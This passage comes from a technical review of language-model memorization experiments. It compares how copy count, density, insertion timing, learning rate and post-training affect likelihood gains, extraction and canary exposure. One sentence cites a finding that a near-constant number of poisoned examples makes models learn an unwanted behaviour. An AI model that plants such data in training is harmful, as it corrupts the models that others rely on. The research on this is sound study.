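| Passages from little-read books | 1 billion | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Passages from little-read books | 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 1 billion | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
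| Test questions | 1 billion | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Test questions | 8 billion | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model memorized about as much from 16 copies as the smaller one did from 64. Having about seven times as many parameters therefore had roughly the same effect as inserting about four times as many copies, although two model sizes are too few to establish a rule. Depth mattered less than size. Among models with 1.2 billion parameters, one with 32 layers memorized slightly more than one with 16, and one with 8 layers memorized slightly less.

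At one copy, the scores are close to chance. The 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on none of these texts scores between 0.49 and 0.52 on the same groups, so 0.54 is weak evidence of memorization. But the test may not be sensitive enough to detect a single copy, because a text's loss depends mostly on how predictable the text is.

### Matched pairs and a ready-made control

Banaei and colleagues removed most of that variation by comparing similar documents. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) trained the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a last pretraining stage. It released the checkpoint between the two stages and what is needed to reconstruct the data order. Banaei and colleagues re-ran the last stage from that checkpoint with the same data in the same order, but replaced 24,081 of its 12.2 million chunks with their own documents.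 AI2's released model serves as the control, so they only had to train the treated model.

They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly papers from the preprint server arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Within each source, they grouped documents by length, sorted them by how well the starting checkpoint predicted them, and paired neighbours. A coin flip decided which document of each pair to insert. For documents that were supposed to be new to the model, they also searched OLMo 2's training data and replaced any candidate that shared 40 or more consecutive words with it. The effect of training on a document is then

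effect = average over pairs of (gain of the inserted document − gain of its held-out partner)

where a document's gain is the raw difference in log-probability per token between the treated and control models.

For the 4,832 pairs with a new document inserted once, the effect was 0.0221 nats per token, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.0212 to 0.0229. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs. A single presentation therefore has an effect that is still measurable at the end of the stage. The design makes this effect slightly easier to detect, because each copy starts at the beginning of a training window, which is also where scoring starts.

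Some arXiv papers received up to 32 copies, and their gains grew almost exactly in proportion:

| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | Effect per copy | Papers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0198 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.0201 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.0199 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.0205 | Not given |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.0227 | 100% |

A fitted power law has an exponent of 1.00 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.04), so over this range the thirty-second copy adds about as much as the first. There is no sign of saturation and little sign that earlier copies make later ones more effective.

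The last column gives the share of inserted papers that a test identifies when it wrongly flags 1 percent of held-out papers. The percentages above one copy are rough, since each count has only about 100 pairs (40 for 32 copies) and so one or two held-out papers determine the cutoff. The test compares the treated model with the control. For new documents inserted once, this comparison gives a membership score of 0.767, on the same scale as the Hubble scores, while the treated model's likelihood alone gives 0.519. Hubble's near-chance scores at one copy are therefore compatible with a small but real likelihood gain.

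Detection also depends on how much scores vary between documents. Stack Exchange posts gained about as much from one copy as arXiv papers did, 0.0251 nats per token, but Banaei and colleagues could identify 52 percent of the posts and only 5.5 percent of the papers. The posts' scores varied less, so a similar average gain was easier to detect. Testing documents together averages out some of this variation. With matched partners and the exact control, 13 pairs are enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data.

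### Texts that gain without being inserted

Papers from arXiv that were never inserted still gained 0.0421 nats per token. Without held-out partners for comparison, an experimenter would therefore attribute a gain of about 0.065 nats per token to the inserted copy, nearly three times the true figure of 0.0232.

A likely reason for this spillover is that the treated model trained on more scientific papers and became better at predicting them in general. Papers supplied 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens. Predictions improved by only 0.0107 nats per token on held-out Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 on Stack Exchange posts. The treated and control runs also used different hardware settings, which may account for part of the shift. Ordinary variation between runs is too small to explain the shift, since two AI2 runs with different data orders differed by an average of only 0.0001 nats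 per token on text neither had seen.

Spillover can make the test give a wrong result with high confidence. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that were in neither model's training data with Stack Exchange posts, and the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Testing more papers wouldn't help, because the difference between the two kinds of document doesn't average out.

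Hubble has a similar effect. Its invented biographies share a template, and the treated models assign a higher likelihood even to biographies that received no copies. The effect was more extreme on ELLie, a test of whether models understand sentences with omitted words. Many of its questions share a first sentence, and the random assignment gave related questions different copy counts. The control models scored close to zero, while the treated models correctly answered more than half of the questions that received no copies. Wei and colleagues therefore ruled out ELLie for studying dilution.

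Comparison groups can also differ before training begins. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a later experiment with inserted test questions, the model still did better on questions with 144 copies than on held-out ones after long clean training. It also did better on questions with 4 copies, the fewest, but not on those with 12 or 36. More copies should not have a weaker effect, so the researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically. Pairing documents of similar difficulty, as in the OLMo 2 experiment, reduces such differences.

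### Steady gains in likelihood, sudden gains in extraction

Exact reproduction can appear suddenly and late even if each copy adds about the same amount of likelihood. For Hubble's Wikipedia passages, it appeared at 16 copies, in a test that gave the model 50 tokens and required the next 100 to match exactly.

This is because a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a constant gain per token compounds over the passage's length. If every copy adds the same number of nats, every copy multiplies the passage's probability by the same factor. The table below applies the gains from the OLMo 2 experiment to a 50-token passage. The last column assumes that the passage's average log-probability was −0.8 nats per token before any copy was inserted.

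| Copies | Total gain over 50 tokens (nats) | Probability multiplied by | Probability of the example passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 × 10^−18 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 3.2 | 1 × 10^−17 |
| 4 | 4.01 | 55 | 2 × 10^−16 |
| 8 | 7.97 | 2,900 | 1 × 10^−14 |
| 16 | 16.4 | 13 million | 6 × 10^−11 |
| 32 | 36.3 | 6 × 10^15 | 0.024 |

Increasing the number of copies from 16 to 32 only slightly more than doubles the likelihood gain, but the passage goes from practically impossible to extract to easy to extract. The average number of times someone would need to sample from the model to obtain it falls from about 18 billion to about 41.

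The calculation rests on several simplifications:

- It applies the average gain over whole papers to every 50-token passage, although some passages surely gain more than others.
- It assumes that the gain doesn't depend on how predictable the passage already was. This can't hold indefinitely, because no token's probability can exceed 1. A passage that starts at −0.5 nats per token can't gain 0.7258.
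- It treats the average gain as if every paper had it. Because of the compounding, a few papers with unusually large gains could account for most successful extractions.

Banaei and colleagues measured likelihood, so the calculation is only illustrative and does not predict how many copies would make a particular passage extractable. The result depends as much on the passage's starting likelihood as on the gain. If the passage started at −2 nats per token, its probability after 32 copies would still be about 2 in 10^28.

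Greedy decoding has its own threshold, because it reproduces a passage exactly only if every true token ranks first. If each of 50 tokens ranked first independently with probability 0.95, all 50 would do so only 8 percent of the time. At 0.99, they would do so 61 percent of the time. A small improvement on the hardest tokens can therefore let a model reproduce a passage that it had repeatedly failed to reproduce.

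In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024) found that memorization rose sharply with the number of copies. They continued training two small GPT-Neo models on about 680,000 news articles and web pages, some of which appeared up to 30 times. They then prompted the models with the beginning of each repeated text and sampled only from the most probable next tokens. The model with 125 million parameters reproduced 1.8 percent of the texts at 12 copies, 9 percent at 14, nearly 70 percent at 20 and over 90 percent at 25.

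When Borec and colleagues sampled from a wider range of tokens, reproduction at 20 copies fell from 69 to 37 percent, so many of the texts were only just extractable. The copy counts don't carry over to pretraining, because Borec and colleagues updated only the attention heads and used batches of 16 texts, which gives each copy far more influence than in a batch of millions of tokens.

Likelihood can also rise without the passage becoming extractable. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) repeated book excerpts up to 256 times but placed them about 4,000 tokens into the training sequence, after unrelated text that varied from copy to copy. With more repetition, the models predicted the excerpts better, but their outputs remained about as different from the originals as unrelated texts are. The compounding calculation therefore can't be applied without considering where a passage sits in its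 training sequence.

### Exact recall after one presentation

Before the OLMo 2 experiment, the most direct test of a single presentation was by Huang and colleagues, who measured exact recall. They continued training Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from a checkpoint at step 80,000, with one new sequence in the first batch. Over the next 200 steps, they repeatedly prompted the model with excerpts of 8 to 64 tokens from the sequence and recorded the longest correct continuation under greedy decoding. They averaged the results over 16 sequences.

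Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the presentation, probably because the optimizer's running average of gradients was still moving the weights. At a batch size of 128, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recalled 12 tokens on average at its peak. When the tokens of each sequence were shuffled, recall was only about 5 tokens. Some of the 12 tokens may reflect ordinary prediction, because the measure takes the best result from many prompts.

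Huang and colleagues obtained even this modest recall under conditions more favourable than ordinary pretraining. The sequences were 224 tokens long, so a batch of 128 held about 29,000 tokens, while a batch in Pythia's pretraining held about 2.1 million. Each token of the inserted sequence therefore had about 73 times its usual weight in the average gradient. The learning rate was about twice what it was at that point in pretraining. They also started with a freshly initialized optimizer, which gives the first few batches an unusually large effect. The model recalled shorter passages as they increased the batch size from 8 to 128. They concluded that a model of this size or smaller is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence word for word after one presentation in ordinary pretraining.

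This is compatible with the single-copy effect in OLMo 2, because a gain of about 0.02 nats per token, as shown earlier, is far too small to make a passage extractable. The average gain over 4,832 pairs is still more than 50 standard errors from zero. Even the larger gains soon after a presentation, up to about 0.08 nats per token, multiply the probability of a 50-token passage by less than 100.

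### Whether count or density matters

Diluting the copies in a larger corpus lowers their density, but it also changes their spacing and the length of training, so its effect on retention may not be due to density alone. Both Hubble corpora use batches of the same size, so a copy has the same weight in its own batch, and the difference in retention must come mostly from what happens between copies and after them. Bordt and colleagues point to forgetting. They inserted all the copies in one early stretch of training, and the advantage from those copies faded as training on other text continued.

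Retention depends on model size as well as density. Bordt and colleagues trained models of increasing size, each on about 20 tokens per parameter (Chinchilla scaling). The largest model had about thirteen times as much training data as the smallest, so the density of a text with four copies fell to about a thirteenth. Yet the accuracy advantage from those four copies rose from 6 to 16 percentage points. A density that is safe for a small model may therefore be unsafe for a larger one.

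The OLMo 2 experiment fixed the length of training, so doubling the number of copies spread over the whole run also doubled their density, and we can't tell from the proportional growth in likelihood which of the two mattered. But Banaei and colleagues also packed four copies of each of 60 papers into 1 percent of the run, which made them 100 times as dense as four copies spread over all of it. The packed papers gained 0.0757 nats per token and the spread-out ones 0.0802. If the packed papers varied about as much as the others, this difference is only about half its standard error. A hundredfold increase in density therefore made little difference to likelihood after four copies.

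A simple model of forgetting can accommodate both results. Suppose that each copy adds the same gain, that gains add up, and that each gain then fades exponentially, falling to 37 percent of its size over every T tokens of further training. If n copies are spread evenly over a run of L tokens, the gain that remains at the end is

remaining gain = n × gain per copy × (T/L) × (1 − e^(−L/T))

The retained gain is close to n times the gain per copy when the run is short compared with T, so it depends on the number of copies. When the run is much longer than T, the retained gain depends on the density of copies and is close to T × (n/L) times the gain per copy. With 16 copies and a T of 50 billion tokens, a 100-billion-token run retains the equivalent of 6.9 fresh copies and a 500-billion-token run retains 1.6. With a T of 1 trillion tokens, dilution has little effect, and the same runs retain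 15.2 and 12.6.

In this model, packing copies together makes no difference on average if the packed windows are scattered over the whole run. The model leaves out changes in the learning rate and any interaction between copies, and the values of T are only examples. It may still explain why dilution can look stronger in extraction than in likelihood. Halving the gain reduces the multiplier on a passage's probability to its square root, for example from 10^15 to about 30 million.

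The same number of copies can have different effects, because the effect of each copy depends on the size of its batch. When Huang and colleagues repeated their inserted sequences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model memorized longer stretches after 20 presentations than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40. But the larger model trained with 40 sequences per batch and the smaller one with 128. Some of the larger model's advantage may therefore have come from each copy making up a larger share of its batch, although its learning rate was lower.

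Whether the number or the density of copies matters more may also depend on what the model is supposed to retain. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the absolute number of planted examples, not their share of the training data, determined whether models learned an unwanted behaviour. Learning a behaviour from many examples differs from reproducing specific text, so the result may not apply to memorizing a passage.

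Hubble's models allow a closer comparison for passages. Sixty-four copies in 500 billion tokens is a density of 0.128 copies per billion tokens, not far below the 0.16 for sixteen copies in 100 billion. If density determines retention, memorization should be similar in both cases, but if the number of copies determines it, memorization should be much stronger with the larger corpus. The length of training still differs between the two cases.

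## Insertion experiments: the time of insertion

Hubble's two corpus sizes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of placement. To study this effect, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. They inserted the texts only in the first or second half of training, or only in one of its four quarters.

### One quarter of the run at a time

The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter of the run showed no measurable memorization of them at the end. The model trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than the original Hubble model, which trained on them throughout, and reproduced more of them exactly.

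This comparison with the original model changes both the timing and the density of the copies. Each of the six models apparently received every copy in a shorter window, so confining the copies to one quarter makes them four times as dense. A passage with 256 copies comes up every 47 updates on average instead of every 188, and a batch contains about 68 inserted copies instead of 17. Density could explain part of the advantage of the last quarter over an even spread, but not the difference between the first quarter and the last, because the copy count and density are the same in both.

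Wei and colleagues also tested a checkpoint every 2,000 updates, using texts with 256 copies. They measured the log-probability of Wikipedia passages and how often the model gave an inserted sentence a higher probability than its paraphrase. In all four quarter-length runs, both measures rose while the model was training on the copies, peaked after the last copy, and then declined. The first-quarter model therefore memorized texts but lost them over the remaining 75 billion tokens.

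### A flat result that hides forgetting

In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of new documents once each, at points spread over the last pretraining stage. At the end of the stage, the likelihood gain was nearly the same for early and late copies. Over the first 90 percent of the stage, inserting a copy 1,000 updates later raised the gain by only 0.00036 nats per token. One might conclude from the finished model alone that it forgets almost nothing over 45 billion tokens.

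Banaei and colleagues scored every document at intervals of 1,000 updates in both the treated and the control run. Just before the treated model trained on a document's copy, the document's gain was within 0.0011 nats per token of zero. The gain jumped after the copy and then declined. Both models trained on the same data apart from the inserted documents, so the decline came from the treated model losing what it had retained from the copy, not from the control model catching up.

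| Placement of the copy | Peak gain (nats per token) | Surviving fraction | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.0177 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.0178 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The effect of the early copies peaked almost four times as high as that of the late ones, but faded so much more that both groups ended at about 0.018. With a learning rate that falls linearly from 0.000074 to zero, the shorter time left to forget a later copy nearly offsets its weaker effect. This might not hold under a different learning-rate schedule.

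The gain fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Averaged over all placements, 68 percent of the peak remained 1,000 to 2,000 updates after the copy, 39 percent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. The true losses are larger, because the first checkpoint after a copy comes 495 updates late on average and misses the true peak. This delay probably lowers the measured peaks of the early copies the most. The learning rate was about a tenth as high for the late copies as for the early ones, yet their measured peak was a quarter as high.

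The final gain also varies more with insertion time than it appears to. Between updates 2,000 and 20,000, the measured slope adds up to a change of 0.0065 nats per token, nearly a third of the average gain of 0.0221. Both groups in the table ended below that average, so the copies inserted between them must have ended above it, at about 0.024 if placements were spread evenly. The model retained the most from copies inserted after much of the training was over but while the learning rate was still substantial.

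*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more study of how training produces a model's behaviour, states that data encountered later has a larger influence. Hubble fits this rule, but the last copies in the OLMo 2 stage do not. *Position* also separates two questions that researchers often confuse: what would change if developers reordered the data and retrained the model, and how each example influenced a particular finished model. Hubble's timing runs address the first question, because each run places the same texts at different points in training. The OLMo 2 curves follow different documents through a single run, and random placement makes it possible to compare early documents with late ones.

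### Learning rate during and after a presentation

The placement of copies in training determines the learning rate during and after each presentation, how capable the model is at that point, and, with several copies, how far apart they are. In a single run with a falling learning rate, most of these factors change together.

The two learning-rate effects are separated most clearly in a search model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, fine-tuned language models to answer a search query with a two-token code that identifies a web page. The largest model they released has 4 billion parameters and covers 201 million pages. The training examples are query-page pairs rather than running text, but they raise the same question of whether the model retains a pair after training on many others.

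They measured the training after a presentation by adding up the learning rates of all later updates:

later learning rate = sum of the learning rates of all updates after the presentation

This sum predicted forgetting better than the number of updates did. In one training round, the correct page stayed among the model's top ten answers up to a sum of about 0.29. The model had forgotten half of the pairs at 0.42 and nearly all of them above 0.56. In another round, the model remembered pairs that were followed by 5,900 updates at low learning rates as well as it remembered pairs presented later.

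Xu and colleagues also varied the batch size from half to four times its usual value, scaling the learning rate in proportion. As the sum grew from 0.035 to 0.21, between 0.65 and 0.72 of the gain survived at every batch size. Forgetting thus depended on how far the updates could move the weights, not on how many other examples the model processed.

To isolate the effect of the learning rate at the presentation, they trained two versions of the model on the same examples in the same order, with different learning-rate schedules. They chose pairs for which the later sum was almost equal, 0.45 in one version and 0.44 in the other. The first version trained on these pairs at 79 percent of the peak learning rate, and the share of searches for which it ranked the right page first rose by 6.2 percentage points. In the second version, which trained on them at 35 percent of the peak, the share rose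 by only 0.3 points. Presentations at 20 percent of the peak or less added almost nothing.

Xu and colleagues recommend presenting important pairs late, but while the learning rate is still at least about a quarter of its peak. The evidence that late presentation helps is mixed. In one round, the model ranked the right page first for 45.3 percent of pairs presented during the final decline of the learning rate and 30.0 percent of pairs presented before it. The difference shrank to 1.8 points, within the noise, when they sampled pairs in proportion to clicks. Another round, with a longer decline, showed no difference.

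The figure of a quarter does not carry over to Hubble, which retained the most from copies placed in the last quarter of training, when its learning rate was below a quarter of the peak throughout. But Hubble's peak is high and its schedule never falls to zero. Its learning rate in the last quarter, between 0.0001 and 0.00004, is close to the range in which OLMo 2's last stage begins. The Hubble texts also had up to 256 copies. The measures differ too, since a small gain in likelihood may not be enough to rank the right page first. OLMo 2 still gained 0.018 nats per token from copies it received at less than 17 percent of the stage's peak learning rate.

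Adding up learning rates helps to explain why OLMo 2 kept a fifth of the gain from its earliest copies while Hubble lost its first-quarter texts. For a learning rate that falls in a straight line to zero, the sum after a copy is

later learning rate = ½ × peak learning rate × number of updates × (share of the run remaining)²

The whole OLMo 2 stage adds up to 0.89. A copy placed halfway through has a quarter of that after it, about 0.22, because the second half of the stage has much lower learning rates than the first. The sums for Hubble, calculated from its published schedule, are much larger:

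| Window in the Hubble run | Average learning rate in the window | Later learning rate after the window |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.00035 | 6.3 |
| Second quarter | 0.00030 | 2.7 |
| Third quarter | 0.00016 | 0.7 |
| Last quarter | 0.00006 | 0 |

The summed learning rate remaining after the first quarter of Hubble's training was about seven times the sum for the entire OLMo 2 stage. Even the earliest copies in OLMo 2 were therefore followed by about as much learning rate as copies inserted at the end of Hubble's third quarter. The experiments are fairly comparable because their models and batches are of similar size. But Hubble started from random weights and OLMo 2 from an extensively trained model, so the same sum may not cause the same amount of forgetting.

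After an early copy in OLMo 2, weight decay shrinks a weight that receives no gradient by about 7 percent, but the likelihood gain from the copy fell by at least 79 percent. Most of the loss must therefore come from later updates that interfere with what the model stored. Xu and colleagues also observed forgetting without weight decay. Weight decay may matter more in Hubble, which uses the same decay coefficient, because after the first quarter of training it would remove nearly half of a weight that receives no gradient.

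Xu and colleagues' results also support forgetting as the explanation for dilution. When they trained models on 32 million pages instead of 8 million, with two presentations of each pair, the models gained 0.09 to 0.67 nats less per pair on the first token of the code. The run was longer, so more training followed the average pair. But among pairs with the same amount of later training, the gain was 0.12 nats larger with 32 million pages. The additional pairs had therefore lowered the average gain by making the run longer, not by crowding out the others.

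### Retention windows and spacing

With a constant learning rate, a model should forget a copy in the same way wherever it is placed in training, unless the model absorbs text differently as it improves. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text with a constant learning rate and no repeated data. At several checkpoints, they compared the model's loss on unseen text with its loss on text it had trained on a known number of tokens earlier. The difference measures how much training on a text improves the model's predictions of it.

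This advantage was largest for text from about 150 million tokens earlier. It shrank substantially between 1 and 5 billion tokens and then approached zero. Zuo and colleagues define the retention window as the period in which the advantage remains above a chosen threshold, but they did not fix the threshold, so the window has no exact length. The curve was the same at checkpoints from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens. They cautiously conclude that how strongly a model memorizes individual tokens doesn't depend on its capabilities, as long as the architecture and optimizer settings stay the same.

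The window can be longer than 1 to 5 billion tokens. In OLMo 2, 39 percent of the peak gain remained after about 8 to 13 billion tokens. That model was ten times larger, and its learning rate was falling. The curve also describes average loss over ordinary text that the model saw once, so the model could remember a few distinctive passages for much longer.

The retention window may help in choosing how far apart to space copies. The model should learn less from a second copy if it still retains most of the first, but after the window it has to learn the text almost from the beginning. Zuo and colleagues tested a version of this idea by repeating 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics data in a fixed order, so that each text returned after the same interval. They lengthened the interval by adding ordinary web text between repetitions and tested the models on new mathematics problems.

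| Tokens between repetitions of a text | Passes at which accuracy peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | About 30 |
| 0.95 billion | About 125 |
| 1.6 billion | About 175 |

A further increase to 3.2 billion tokens made little difference. Longer spacing thus allowed more repetition before accuracy declined, up to a limit. With no web text, accuracy was much worse than at an interval of 0.85 billion tokens, although the interval was only slightly shorter, at 0.8 billion. The added web text must therefore have helped partly by making the data more varied, as well as by separating the copies.

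These tests measure how well a model solves new problems, not how much of each repeated text it retains. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) didn't measure retention either. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, they repeated specialized data one to seven times and measured loss on held-out text of the same kind. Loss on mathematics was lowest at about five repetitions, far fewer than the best counts for spaced repetition. The two experiments used different models, data mixtures and tests, so the difference can't be attributed to spacing.

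In the closest evidence on retention, packing four copies of an OLMo 2 paper together gave nearly the same final gain as spreading them out. The packed copies arrived well within any plausible retention window, so if overlap between copies mattered much, the later ones should have added less. But the comparison could have missed a modest effect, and it doesn't show what happens with hundreds of copies or in exact recall.

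### Do better models absorb text more readily?

A model that has trained for longer might need fewer copies to memorize a passage. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They took checkpoints after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 updates and continued training from each, inserting new sequences once in every 50,000 or 10,000 training examples. They then measured the longest stretch that the model could reproduce correctly, after 40 copies for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one. Later checkpoints recalled longer stretches.

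Later checkpoints are also better at ordinary prediction, and a small improvement in prediction can look like a large improvement in memorization. If each true token ranks first with a probability of 0.90, independently of the others, the model continues correctly for 9 tokens on average before its first mistake, compared with 19 tokens at a probability of 0.95.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the tokens of each sequence in random order, to reduce the role of ordinary prediction. Models generally recalled less of these shuffled sequences than of the originals, but later checkpoints again recalled more than earlier ones. Better knowledge of grammar can't explain this, because shuffling destroys the grammar. Later checkpoints could still be better at predicting which words appear together, or they could have become better at storing arbitrary sequences, as in the meta-memorization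 experiments.

This result seems to conflict with the identical retention curves that Zuo and colleagues found. The difference in training stage explains only part of the conflict. Pythia's checkpoint at 1,000 updates had trained on about 2 billion tokens, far fewer than the 20 billion of the earliest checkpoint used for the retention curves. But Pythia's other two checkpoints, at about 21 and 168 billion tokens, fall within the range of checkpoints used for those curves, and recall still improved between them.

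However, the retention curves show an average advantage in loss after one presentation, while Huang and colleagues measured exact recall after 20 or 40. Two checkpoints could gain the same number of nats from a copy and still differ in recall, because one of them predicted the text better to begin with. Repeated copies might also build on each other more effectively in a later model, which an experiment with single presentations can't detect.

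Neither experiment shows which texts remain at the end of a full training run. Huang and colleagues measured recall right after the copies, so their results correspond to the peak of a forgetting curve. A text inserted at Pythia's 80,000th update would go through 63,000 more updates before training ended, and one inserted at the 1,000th would go through 142,000. The OLMo 2 curves cover both the peak and the end, but they are weak evidence about the model's ability. The last stage added only about 1 percent to the model's training, so the fall in its peaks probably reflects the learning rate.

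A cleaner test would insert the same text at several checkpoints with the same learning rate and batch size, prepare the optimizer the same way each time, and continue every run under the same schedule. The gain shortly after insertion would show how readily the model learns the text at each checkpoint, and the fraction of that gain remaining later would show how long the model retains it.

### What remains after post-training

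Developers usually train a finished base model further before releasing it as an assistant. Banaei and colleagues applied AI2's complete post-training procedure to both the treated and the control model, with the same data in the same order. First, supervised fine-tuning trained the models on example answers. Direct preference optimization then trained them to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions to mathematics problems and, in its first part, following instructions. The researchers measured the average gain from documents inserted once after each step:

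| After | Gain (nats per token) | Share of the original gain | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last pretraining stage | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 |
| Preference optimization | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 |

The final row is for the checkpoint that corresponds to AI2's released assistant, OLMo 2 1B Instruct, so post-training left 89 percent of the average gain. This may be partly because post-training changes the weights relatively little. The learning rates in supervised fine-tuning add up to about 0.20, less than a quarter of the sum for the last pretraining stage, and the other two steps add very little. Most documents had also already lost the fastest-fading part of their gain before post-training began.

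The gain recovered from 70 to 90 percent even though preference optimization did not train the models on the inserted documents again, so supervised fine-tuning must have hidden part of the gain without erasing it. Supervised fine-tuning may have made the two models' probabilities more alike on all text, and preference optimization may then have partly reversed this. A drop in likelihood gain after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost the text.

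The gains of individual documents also changed a lot, even though the average hardly fell. Across pairs, the gain after the last pretraining stage had a correlation of only 0.32 with the gain after reinforcement learning, so a document that stood out in the base model may not stand out in the assistant. Inserted documents became harder to identify because the gains varied more. The membership score for Stack Exchange posts dropped from 0.962 to 0.745, while the score for arXiv papers rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737.

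### Placing sensitive text early

Wei and colleagues conclude from the timing runs that developers can reduce memorization by placing sensitive text early in training. Their results support this for a 1-billion-parameter model that then trains for another 75 billion tokens, much of it at a high learning rate. But in OLMo 2's last pretraining stage, moving a copy from the end to the beginning would have left the final gain about the same, and moving it to the middle would probably have increased it.

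The advice therefore depends on the training schedule. Later training protects an early text, but a text at the start of a short final stage with a falling learning rate gets little of it. Developers often reserve this stage for their best data, which may include books and other copyrighted works. Moving such text into the main pretraining stage should protect it more than moving it earlier in the final stage, although neither experiment tested this.

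Inserting text early may also not be enough to limit memorization in larger models. All six timing runs used models with 1 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models memorized more from the same number of copies. In the search experiments by Xu and colleagues, larger models learned more from each presentation, but models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters forgot at nearly the same rate. If pretraining works the same way, a larger model memorizes more at first and retains more after the same amount of later training.

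The tests in the timing runs could have missed a gain as small as the one in OLMo 2. Also, the texts inserted early were strongly memorized for part of the run, so a developer who releases intermediate checkpoints could expose text that the final model no longer reproduces.

The advice is harder to apply to an ordinary corpus than in an experiment. Wei and colleagues removed overlapping documents, so no later copy could reinforce the memorization. On the web, a leaked address or a popular article may appear in many slightly different versions. A developer would have to find nearly all of them to move them to the start of training, and could then delete any that aren't needed. Early placement is therefore most useful for text that developers want a model to learn from but not reproduce, such as books.

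## Insertion experiments: context, training objective and other inserted texts

The number and timing of copies determine when a model trains on a text, but not what it has to learn from each copy. Training changes the weights in response to prediction errors, which depend on the context before each token and on which tokens count toward the loss. Two secrets inserted the same number of times can therefore be at opposite ends of the exposure scale.

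### Secrets the model can copy

Schwarzschild and colleagues, at OpenAI, demonstrated this in supervised fine-tuning, where the loss covers only the answer. In one task, the prompt is a customer's message to a bank, and the answer is the message's category. The canaries add an invented customer and a four-digit reference code, and the answer always includes the code. In one version, the prompt also contains the code, so the model can copy it. In the other, the prompt has "[redacted]" in place of the code, so the model has to learn which code belongs to which customer.

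After training, the researchers hid the code in every prompt and calculated exposure, which is about 1 for a model that never trained on the canaries. They did the same with questions about financial tables and with screenshots from which a model has to type a code. The table gives median exposures:

| Model and task | Code hidden in training | Code visible in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank messages | 13.29 after 16 copies | Below 1.2 after 64 copies |
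| Qwen3-14B, financial tables | 13.29 after 32 copies | 0.87 after 512 copies |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 14.29 after 4 copies | 1.39 after 128 copies |

The scores for hidden codes are the highest possible. The maximum is larger for screenshots because the researchers ranked each screenshot code among 20,000 candidates instead of 10,000.

The models trained on visible codes had learned to copy the code from the prompt. When the prompt contained a different code, GPT-OSS-20B output the new one every time.

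The size of the prediction error explains most of this. If a model gives the correct token a probability of p, the error signal for that token is 1 − p. A hidden digit starts near p = 0.1, so its error is 0.9. If the model copies a visible digit with a probability of 0.999, the error is 0.001, and the errors from 512 copies add up to about 0.5, less than the initial error from one copy of a hidden digit. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters already copied all 256 codes correctly in one test. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a randomly initialized model, which can't yet copy, might memorize even visible secrets.

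In this setup, showing the secret in the prompt prevents memorization only because the loss excludes the prompt. In pretraining, the loss normally covers the whole document, including the first mention of a code, which the model can't copy from earlier text. Repeating an email address within a web page therefore doesn't stop a model from memorizing it.

### Encoded secrets

Schwarzschild and colleagues also put codes in the prompt in forms the model couldn't simply copy. For example, they wrote 2893 as 00101101001101 in binary or as "cherry apple kiwi cherry" in fruit names. In the fruit version, the first fruit stands for the first digit, and each later fruit stands for the last digit of the sum of two neighbouring digits. In the two smaller Qwen3 models, with 16 or more copies, exposure for both encodings was between the scores for visible and hidden codes.

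After 64 copies, both models produced all 64 training codes from their encoded forms, but they decoded none of 256 new binary strings and only four or five of 256 new fruit strings. They had memorized which string goes with which code without learning the general decoding rule. When the researchers moved a fruit string to another person's email, both models output the code that belonged to the string in all 64 cases. In associative memory terms, the string had become the key, and the person's name had little influence.

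An audit that leaves the string out of the prompt can miss this kind of memorization. In single runs with up to 512 copies of each binary canary, the models produced every code when the prompt contained its string and none when it didn't. Low exposure in such an audit therefore shows that a model hasn't linked the code to the rest of the prompt, but the weights may still hold information about the code.

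In the screenshot task, the models often output the original code when the researchers replaced a binary string with a new one, so they must also have linked that code to the rest of the screenshot.

### Paraphrases instead of exact copies

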